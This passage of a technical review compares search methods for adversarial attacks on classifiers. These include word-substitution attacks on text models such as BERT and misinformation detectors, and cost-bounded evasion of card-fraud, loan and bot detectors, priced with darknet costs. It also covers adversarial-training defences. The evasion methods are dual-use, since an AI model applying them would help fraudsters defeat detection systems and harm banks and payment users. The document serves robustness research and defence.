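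| Search | Short film reviews: success | Queries | Yelp reviews: success | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word ranking | 54.0% | 40 | 54.3% | 238 | 9.4% |
| Greedy (B = 1) | 59.4% | 69 | 63.2% | 1,480 | 4.8% |
| Beam search, B = 4 | 64.6% | 170 | 65.9% | 5,033 | 4.5% |
| Beam search, B = 8 | 65.8% | 303 | 67.3% | 9,674 | 4.5% |
| Genetic algorithm | 65.6% | 1,063 | 62.1% | 8,257 | 6.7% |
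| Particle swarm | 65.4% | 2,078 | 74.9% | 28,971 | 9.7% |

Word ranking, as in TextFooler, deletes each word in turn to see how much it matters, then replaces words in order of importance. Particle swarm optimisation moves a population of 60 texts towards the best ones found so far.

On the short film reviews, going from greedy search to a beam of eight raised success by 6.4 points and took 234 extra queries. On the much longer Yelp reviews, it raised success by 4.1 points and took about 8,200 extra queries. The extra queries rose so much on Yelp because the number of queries in both searches can grow with the square of the text's length. For a text of W words with T replacements each, greedy search may query W · T texts at each of up to W steps, or up to W² · T in total, and a beam of width B multiplies this by B. Word ranking needs only about W · T queries, so its total grows linearly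 with length.

The last column connects the two budgets. On Yelp, word ranking used a sixth as many queries as greedy search but changed twice as many words. Beam search changed the fewest words. Particle swarm had the highest success rate but used many queries and changed many words, so a larger query budget doesn't necessarily lead to smaller changes. Yoo and colleagues recommend word ranking for long texts or tight query budgets, and beam search or particle swarm otherwise.

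Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, replied that the benchmark was too easy and its rules too strict for the search to matter. Under the strictest rules, the average word in the vocabulary had only 0.72 permitted replacements. Under those rules, a beam search of width eight succeeded on 21.8 per cent of the short film reviews with 175 queries, while trying random replacements and keeping those that helped succeeded on 17.3 per cent with 15 queries. The random method could change the same word repeatedly, which the other methods couldn't, but the beam search's extra 160 queries still seem to have gained little.

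Without the rules, random replacement succeeded on 98.7 per cent of reviews with 16 queries, while greedy search needed 1,112 to succeed on all of them. But random replacement changed 37.5 per cent of the words, compared with 9.2 per cent for greedy search. Greedy search used nearly all of its extra queries to make the change smaller. The smaller change justifies the extra queries if a person has to read the text and find nothing wrong with it, but not if only the classifier will see it.

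Wider search can matter more when success is rare. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) concerns attacks on the explanation of a model's decision, not the decision itself. On one dataset, greedy search never succeeded at three of the thresholds tested, while a genetic algorithm succeeded on 6, 24 and 29 per cent of texts, with similar amounts of change.

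A beam can also keep some of the candidates that greedy search discards. The version in *BeamAttack* (2023) lets the previous round's candidates compete with the new ones for the B places, so a good text stays in the beam through a round of bad replacements. It still discards more than BFF's queue, which keeps every candidate.

In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) extended this method and used it to attack misinformation detectors. It fooled a detector that had already been through adversarial training on practically every fact-checking text, and an automatic measure rated the changed texts as similar in meaning to the originals. But human judges found that only 7 per cent of a sample kept the original meaning, while 63 per cent had changed it and 30 per cent were nonsense. The replacements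 came from a language model, which generates words that fit the sentence, including opposites. The attack could also delete words. Better searching can't make up for edges that change the meaning, and a stronger search may find them more reliably.

### Learning from earlier queries

An attacker can also save queries by reusing the results of earlier ones. Lv and colleagues keep a record, across all the texts attacked so far, of how much each replacement lowered the model's confidence. For a word they have seen before, they query only the replacements that a statistical test marks as better than a reference candidate. Their attack used 32.6 per cent fewer queries on average than existing attacks, with similar success. The saving is limited because the attack still uses one query per word for ranking. URET's table applies the same idea to other kinds of data.

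In *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022) present an attack that learns as it queries variants of a single text. They criticise word-ranking attacks for fixing the order in advance and changing each word at most once. If a text has ten words with three synonyms each, such an attack can reach at most 31 of the 4¹⁰ (about a million) possible texts. Their attack uses Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model predicts the scores of untested texts from the tested ones, and these predictions are used to choose the next texts to query. The model also learns which positions matter.

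With the same synonyms and rules, the Bayesian optimisation attack used fewer queries and changed fewer words than word ranking. Against BERT on news articles, it succeeded on 77.4 per cent of texts with 217 queries, while a word-ranking attack succeeded on 57.1 per cent with 367. On the texts where both succeeded, it changed 14.0 per cent of the words and word ranking changed 17.8 per cent. On long film reviews, Bayesian optimisation and particle swarm both always succeeded, but Bayesian optimisation needed 352 queries on average and particle swarm needed 113,343.

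Lee and colleagues handle the two budgets in separate stages. The attack first looks for any adversarial text, however many words it changes, and then uses more queries to look for one nearby that changes fewer. On short film reviews, the first stage took 25 queries on average, and the two stages together took 94.

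## Potential Search and A* compared on fraud and loan classifiers

None of the attacks described so far used Potential Search. Kireev and colleagues tried it in their 2023 study of models that detect card fraud, assess loan applications and detect Twitter bots. They treat evasion as bounded-cost search and compare four ways of choosing the next change in a black-box attack, including the priorities of A* and Potential Search. However, the main comparison doesn't test the full algorithms, because the search keeps only one waiting node.

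### A price for every change

An edge in their graph sets one feature to any other feasible value, and each feature has its own price. The cost of an attack is the sum over all features, where an unchanged feature costs nothing:

c(x, x′) = c₁(x₁, x′₁) + … + cₘ(xₘ, x′ₘ)

This formula can't represent prices that depend on other features, such as the price of fake reviews in the marketplace example, which is lower for a verified account. Because of this restriction, the order of the changes doesn't affect the total.

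| Dataset | Records | What the attacker can change, with price | Gain from success |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEECIS | about 600,000 card transactions | device type $0.10, email domain $0.20, card type $20 | transaction amount |
| TwitterBot | over 3,400 accounts | likes or retweets per tweet $0.025, tweets or replies $2 | number of followers |
| HomeCredit | about 300,000 home-loan applications | 28 features, most priced between $0.10 and $1,000 | loan amount |

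The prices are what hypothetical attackers would pay. Some, such as $20 for a payment card and $10 for a SIM card, come from darknet markets. Others are guesses, such as $1,000 for a fake university diploma.

Applicants can also raise their credit score by paying someone with better credit to share it. In the extended version of the paper, Kireev and colleagues assume that each deal costs $10,000 and halves the distance to a perfect score of 1. Raising a score from x to x′ then costs 10,000 · log₂((1 − x)/(1 − x′)) dollars, so going from 0.9 to 0.95 costs as much as going from 0.5 to 0.75.

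Because of the IEEECIS prices, most differences between budgets don't change an attacker's options. Changing both the device and the email domain costs $0.30, and changing the card as well brings the total to $20.30. An attacker can therefore make the same changes with $10 as with $1, and the same changes with $30 as with unlimited money.

### A budget for each transaction

A fixed budget doesn't account for how much the attacker would earn. In their conference talk, Kireev and colleagues describe a fraudulent payment of $267. The attacker switches from Visa to MasterCard for $20, uses a different email domain for $0.50 and changes the billing country for $14. The attack costs $34.50 and leaves a profit of $232.50. If the payment were $28, the attacker would lose $6.50 by making the same changes.

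An attacker who wants a profit calculates a gain-based budget for each input, C = G − τ, where G is the gain and τ is the minimum profit. The comparison of priorities uses τ = 0, so the attacker accepts any attack that doesn't lose money. With that setting, the budget covers all three changes for every IEEECIS transaction of at least $20.30.

On TwitterBot, the gain is the number of followers, which in effect values each follower at a dollar. Success rates drop from about 80 per cent with a $1,000 budget to about 21 per cent with the gain-based budget. That drop depends as much on the assumed value of a follower as on the detector.

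If the attacker can also change the payment amount, the gain-based budget differs from node to node, so h/(C − g) has no single C. Kireev and colleagues tested this case by charging $1 for every dollar added to the payment. The extra cost cancels the extra gain, so the attacker can raise the amount to evade the classifier without losing profit. Being able to change the amount made no substantial difference against undefended models.

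### Four ways to rank the next change

The study writes all four priorities with the same symbol for the classifier's output. In Universal Greedy and Basic Greedy, the symbol has to mean confidence in the class the attacker wants. In A* and Potential Search, it means confidence in the opposite class, and so serves as an estimate of the remaining cost. In terms of q, this makes the heuristic h(t) = 1 − q(t). If the search has just expanded v, and t is a child that costs ω(v, t) to reach from v, the four rules are:

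- Universal Greedy takes the child with the largest (q(t) − q(v)) / ω(v, t), the rise in confidence per dollar.
- A* takes the child with the smallest ω(v, t) + λ · (1 − q(t)), where λ is a positive number that sets how much the heuristic counts.
- Potential Search takes the child with the smallest (1 − q(t)) / (C − ω(v, t)).
- Basic Greedy takes the child with the largest q(t) divided by the cost so far.

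Kireev and colleagues propose Universal Greedy, a method they adapted from heuristics for problems in which each item adds some value and the total cost has a limit.

An invented transaction shows how the rules differ. It starts at q = 0.30, the threshold is 0.50, and the attacker has $30. The best value in each column is in bold.

| Change | q afterwards | Universal Greedy | A*, λ = 1 | Potential Search | Basic Greedy |
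|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device, $0.10 | 0.31 | 0.100 | **0.79** | 0.0231 | **3.10** |
| Email domain, $0.20 | 0.36 | **0.300** | 0.84 | **0.0215** | 1.80 |
| Card, $20 | 0.60 | 0.015 | 20.40 | 0.0400 | 0.03 |

Universal Greedy and Potential Search change the email domain. A* and Basic Greedy change the device instead because it costs ten cents less, even though this change is nearly useless.

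With a budget of $267, Potential Search would buy the card instead, because (1 − 0.60)/247 is smaller than (1 − 0.36)/266.8. The card change succeeds at once. The other three rules don't use C, so their choices stay the same.

A*'s choice depends on λ, the exchange rate between confidence and dollars. In the example, A* changes the email domain if λ is between 2 and 82.5 and buys the card if λ is higher. The study's lists of settings give no value for λ, so its A* results are for a single unknown rate. Potential Search doesn't need λ, because multiplying h by a constant doesn't change the order in which Potential Search expands states.

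### The success rates

The success rate is the share of correctly classified test inputs for which the search found an adversarial example within the budget. The figures below are percentages averaged over three models: logistic regression, XGBoost (boosted trees), and TabNet (a neural network designed for tables).

| Budget on IEEECIS | Universal Greedy | A* | Potential Search | Basic Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
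| $10 | 45.32 | 42.37 | 45.32 | 42.37 |
| $30 | 56.57 | 55.62 | 55.14 | 55.46 |
| Gain-based | 56.22 | 55.34 | 56.18 | 55.38 |
| Unlimited | 68.20 | 53.47 | – | 53.82 |

| Budget on TwitterBot | Universal Greedy | A* | Potential Search | Basic Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 80.24 | 77.56 | 79.95 | 80.40 |
| $10,000 | 85.35 | 84.45 | 85.19 | 85.04 |
| Gain-based | 21.63 | 20.29 | 21.48 | 21.63 |
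| Unlimited | 87.00 | 86.25 | – | 86.85 |

Potential Search has no result for an unlimited budget, because dividing by an infinite C gives every child a priority of zero. As C grows, the order in which it ranks nodes approaches the order given by h alone, so a greedy search on q could have provided the missing result.

With $10 on IEEECIS, Universal Greedy ties with Potential Search, and A* ties with Basic Greedy, the same pairs as in the invented transaction. The 3-point gap between the pairs may have the same cause, choosing the cheapest change even when it achieves little.

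With a $30 budget, Potential Search has the lowest success rate, 1.4 percentage points below Universal Greedy and half a point below A*. Every combination of changes fits that budget, so overspending can't explain its failures.

On TwitterBot, the success rates within each row differ by multiples of about 0.15 points, which is probably the effect of one account attacked on one of the three models. If so, Universal Greedy succeeds two more times than Potential Search with $1,000, once more with $10,000 and once more with the gain-based budget. These differences are too small to rank the two methods. A* trails Universal Greedy by about eighteen successes with $1,000 and six with $10,000.

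The largest and least credible gap in either table is on IEEECIS without a limit, where Universal Greedy reaches 68.20 per cent and A* only 53.47. All the changes together cost $20.30, so removing a $30 limit gives the attacker no new options, and neither rule uses C. Their success rates should therefore be the same as with the $30 limit, but Universal Greedy gains almost 12 points and A* loses 2. Perhaps the unlimited runs used different test inputs or a different setup.

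The study also divides each success rate by the running time. With a cost bound of $30 on IEEECIS, the ratio is 4.80 for Universal Greedy, 4.01 for Potential Search and 3.83 for A*. On TwitterBot, the ratios for the four rules are within about 4 per cent of each other. Universal Greedy is therefore a sensible default, mostly because it is a little faster.

### What remains of A* and Potential Search with one waiting node

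Kireev and colleagues ran this comparison with a beam size of B = 1, so the search keeps only the best child after each expansion. As a result, A* can't guarantee finding the cheapest attack. A larger beam alone wouldn't fix this, because confidence isn't an admissible estimate of the remaining cost in dollars. Potential Search can miss an attack that fits the budget because it can't return to a discarded node. The tables therefore compare four rules for choosing the next step of a greedy search, rather than the full A* and Potential Search algorithms.

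The IEEECIS graph also gives the search rules little chance to produce different results. In the printed algorithm, the search continues when q falls, moving to the best unvisited child for up to 100,000 rounds on this dataset. It can fail only at an input where it has already visited all neighbours within the cost bound, by which time it has tried every email domain with that device and card. With three changeable features, the search may cover much of the graph under any rule. HomeCredit, with 28 changeable features, would have been a harder test, but the comparison doesn't include it.

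The heuristic also puts Potential Search at a disadvantage. An estimate of the remaining cost should reach zero at the threshold, but 1 − q is still 0.5 there. Using 0.5 − q would lower the estimate by the same constant at every node that isn't a goal, which would affect Potential Search but not A*.

Suppose the budget is $10. One input cost $1 to reach and has q = 0.10, and another cost $6 and has q = 0.45. Potential Search selects the input with the lower priority value. With h = 1 − q, the values are 0.90/9 = 0.100 and 0.55/4 = 0.138, so it selects the first input, which is still far from the threshold. With h = 0.5 − q, they are 0.40/9 = 0.044 and 0.05/4 = 0.013, so it selects the second.

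### Last step or total cost

The printed formula for Potential Search subtracts only the cost of the latest change, ω(v, t), from C. The algorithm that Stern and colleagues defined subtracts the total cost of all changes since the start. The two versions agree on the first step but can differ later, even when only one node is waiting to be expanded.

Suppose the attacker has a budget of $10 and has already spent $6. One child costs another $1 and has h = 0.4, and the other costs another $3 and has h = 0.2.

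| Child | Latest cost only | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1 more, h = 0.4 | 0.4/(10 − 1) = 0.044 | 0.4/(10 − 7) = 0.133 |
| $3 more, h = 0.2 | 0.2/(10 − 3) = 0.029 | 0.2/(10 − 9) = 0.200 |

The printed formula selects the $3 change, which leaves the attacker with $1. The original rule selects the $1 change, which leaves $3.

The printed A* formula also uses only the latest cost, but this makes no difference when B = 1. All the children have the same parent, so adding the money already spent would raise every priority by the same amount.

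The formulas may just be loose notation. The study also gives a step cost for uniform-cost search, and says that this search is guaranteed to find the lowest-cost attack, which is true only if it uses total costs. The extended version has the same formulas, and neither version links to code that would show which costs the searches used. The group's public library, spring-epfl's *trickster*, belongs to the 2018 study by Kulynych and colleagues.

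On IEEECIS the choice hardly matters, because the two cheap changes total only $0.30 and the attacker needs to buy a card at most once. It could matter more on TwitterBot, where several purchases may each use a large part of the budget. In either case, the algorithm checks the total cost of every child against C before keeping it, so any attack it returns is within the budget.

### How a greedy search can waste a budget

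Suppose an input has q = 0.40, the threshold is 0.50 and the budget is $10. Only two changes are available. One costs $1 and adds 0.02 to q, and the other costs $10 and adds 0.19. Universal Greedy picks the $1 change because it adds 0.020 per dollar, compared with 0.019 for the other. That raises q to 0.42 and leaves $9, which isn't enough for the $10 change. The $10 change alone would have raised q to 0.59, which is above the threshold.

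Basic Greedy makes the same mistake. Potential Search also makes it if the formula is used as printed, because the $10 change makes the denominator zero and is ranked last. A* avoids the mistake only if λ is above about 53.

The attacker could avoid this failure without extra queries by testing children as soon as the search generates them. The search already queries the classifier about each child to rank it, and that query shows that the $10 change succeeds. Stern and colleagues' version of Potential Search stops as soon as it generates a successful child. The printed algorithm tests an input only when removing it from OPEN, and with B = 1 the successful child never reaches that test.

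Early testing isn't always enough. Suppose q starts at 0.35 and the $10 change is replaced by two $5 changes that add 0.095 each. Universal Greedy again buys the $1 change first, then one $5 change, and stops at q = 0.465 with $4 left. Buying both $5 changes would have reached 0.54 for exactly $10, but neither is enough alone, so testing the first set of children doesn't find this solution.

Potential Search with a full queue and early testing solves this case. With h = 1 − q, it too expands the $1 child first, at a priority of 0.63/9 = 0.070. The children of that node have a priority of 0.535/4 = 0.134, so the search next expands one of the $5 children, which is already in the queue at 0.555/5 = 0.111, and generates the successful attack. With h = 0.5 − q, the search expands a $5 child first and never needs to expand the $1 child.

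### Wider beams

A wider beam should prevent some of these failures, so Kireev and colleagues also ran Universal Greedy with B = 10 and B = 100. The table gives success rates on IEEECIS as percentages.

| Budget | B = 1 | B = 10 | B = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 45.32 | 45.32 | 45.32 |
| $30 | 56.57 | 56.01 | 56.53 |
| Gain-based | 56.22 | 55.65 | 56.18 |
| Unlimited | 68.20 | 56.01 | 56.53 |

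With a limited budget, widening the beam lowered the success rate by less than one point, if at all, but made the search much slower. With a $10 budget, success divided by running time fell from 3.78 at B = 1 to 2.14 at B = 10 and 0.66 at B = 100. The study reports equivalent results on TwitterBot and concludes that one waiting node is the best choice.

It also states that the success rates for all beam sizes agree to within a percentage point, but its figures for an unlimited budget differ by 12 points. Each of the two wider beams has the same success rate with $30 as with an unlimited budget, as expected from the prices, which strengthens the suspicion that 68.20 is wrong. A $30 limit could matter if a second change of card counted as another $20, but then removing the limit should have helped the wider beams as well.

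The tie at $10 suggests that the greedy search had already found every adversarial example within that budget, in which case wider beams would find no more. Only the device and the email domain can change, and a beam of 100 would cover most of the combinations.

Universal Greedy's priority is also poorly suited to a wider beam, because it measures how much the latest change raised q per dollar and ignores how close the input is to the threshold. This works for children of the same parent, because they all start from the same q. In a longer queue, an input whose q just rose from 0.05 to 0.15 for $1 ranks ahead of one whose q rose from 0.44 to 0.49 for $1, although the second is almost at the threshold. The beam test therefore doesn't show how much a longer queue would help Potential Search, whose priority measures all waiting inputs against the same budget.

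### Comparison with gradients and with the cheapest attack

The gradient baseline was projected gradient descent, an attack from image research that repeatedly shifts pixels, adapted here to categories and costs. It treats each category as a set of numbers that can change gradually, limits the total cost of the changes, and then moves the result to a feasible input. Kireev and colleagues ran it only against TabNet, with 100 and 1,000 steps. The method needs a model with gradients, which rules out XGBoost. Universal Greedy had a higher success rate and lower costs at every budget, although it could only query the model.

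A stronger gradient attack might have done much better. In 2024, Cordy and co-authors presented CAPGD, a gradient attack for tabular data that adapts its own settings and lowers a model's accuracy by up to 81 percentage points more than previous gradient attacks. They also combined it with the search-based attack MOEVA to form CAA. The 2023 result therefore shows that a simple greedy search beats a basic gradient attack, but not that search beats gradient attacks on tabular data in general.

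Uniform-cost search found the minimum adversarial cost for comparison. On TabNet, Universal Greedy's attacks had 1.03 times the minimum cost on average. Across all three models, the average was 1.80 times the minimum and the median was 1, so at least half of the attacks had the minimum cost. A few had more than 100 times the minimum cost.

The IEEECIS prices explain these outliers. An attack that doesn't involve buying a card costs at most $0.30, three times the cheapest possible attack. An attack that costs more than 100 times the minimum must therefore include buying a card when changing only the device or the email domain would have been enough. If one attack in 125 cost 100 times the minimum and all the others cost the minimum, the average ratio would already be about 1.8.

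A fraudster who moves hundreds of dollars per transaction can tolerate occasionally wasting $20. The same error matters more to a defender who uses the greedy result to measure robustness, because an attack that seems to require $20 may require only ten cents. On a graph this small, the defender can run uniform-cost search instead.

### Training against the attacks

Attacks on undefended models made large profits under the assumed prices. The average successful attack on TabNet earned $125 on IEEECIS, and almost every transaction in the test data had an adversarial example. Attacks on the logistic regression had a success rate at least 50 percentage points lower, but that model classified only 62 per cent of transactions correctly. On HomeCredit, the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000. These figures count the whole loan as profit, so they apply only to a borrower who repays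 nothing.

The usual defence is to train on adversarial examples, but the graph search is too slow for this. In their talk, Kireev and colleagues say it takes 1 to 10 seconds per input. Even at one second each, one pass over 600,000 transactions would take a week, and the IEEECIS models needed 400 passes over their training data.

They therefore train against a gradient attack on an easier version of the problem, in which a feature can be partly one category and partly another. Changing the card halfway then costs $10. The relaxed cost never exceeds the real one, so the set of inputs the model trains against includes every real attack within the budget. It also includes many inputs that nobody could produce, and guarding against those reduces accuracy.

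On IEEECIS, the undefended TabNet model is 77 per cent accurate. Training against a $1 budget lowers this to 73 per cent, and training against $10 lowers it to 69 per cent, although a real attacker with $10 has no more options than one with $1. The extra $9 makes a difference only in the relaxed version, where an attacker can buy part of a card.

Another defence is to ignore every feature the attacker can change. On IEEECIS, a model trained this way is immune to all these attacks and is 68.5 per cent accurate. Adversarial training against a $30 budget is a worse choice because it gives only 66 per cent accuracy. On TwitterBot, ignoring the purchasable features lowers accuracy only from 77.5 to 77.3 per cent, so Kireev and colleagues didn't try adversarial training there. On HomeCredit, it lowers accuracy from 68 to 55.6 per cent, which leaves much more room for adversarial training to help.

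They trained one group of models against a fixed budget and another against gain-based budgets. Both defences worked against the kind of attack they were meant for, as long as the defender didn't greatly underestimate the attacker's budget. The results differed when the attacker had another objective:

- Training against gain-based budgets also reduced the success of attackers with fixed budgets on both datasets.
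- Training against fixed budgets helped against profit-seeking attackers on IEEECIS but did little on HomeCredit. The model trained against a $4,000 budget even let them earn more in some cases.

Training with a fixed budget protects small and large loans equally, but a profit-seeking attacker cares most about the large ones. Gain-based training concentrates on protecting those. On HomeCredit, training a model against attackers who wanted at least $1 million in profit reduced the attack success rate by 40 per cent with no loss of accuracy. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's objective should therefore prefer gain-based training. When the attacker could also change the payment amount, this training still helped, but stricter versions no longer gave consistently better protection.

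The training method needs gradients, so it can't protect XGBoost directly. A follow-up paper, *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023), replaces categories with numerical representations meant to carry robustness from one model to another, including models that aren't neural networks.

### Features that depend on each other

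The 2023 experiments treat the changeable features as independent, and Kireev and colleagues deliberately left out features that depend on one another. Real fraud detectors often use running totals, such as the amount spent on a card in the past week. Changing one payment then changes the features of later payments, so an attack that ignores this may fail in practice.

*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* handles this problem by applying the attack to the raw data and then updating the totals approximately, because exact updates would be too slow to repeat throughout training. The resulting model withstood several kinds of attack, including some not used in training, but its performance on ordinary data was 4 to 7 per cent lower.

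Prices are harder to correct than features because the defender can't observe them. Kireev and colleagues say the main limitation of their defences is that the defender has to guess the attacker's objective, prices, budget and expected gain. Underestimating a price does no harm. If the defender assumes that a card costs $20 and the attacker pays $30, protection against a given budget still holds. But if the attacker can get a card for $5, an attack that the defender expected to cost $20 fits into a $10 budget.
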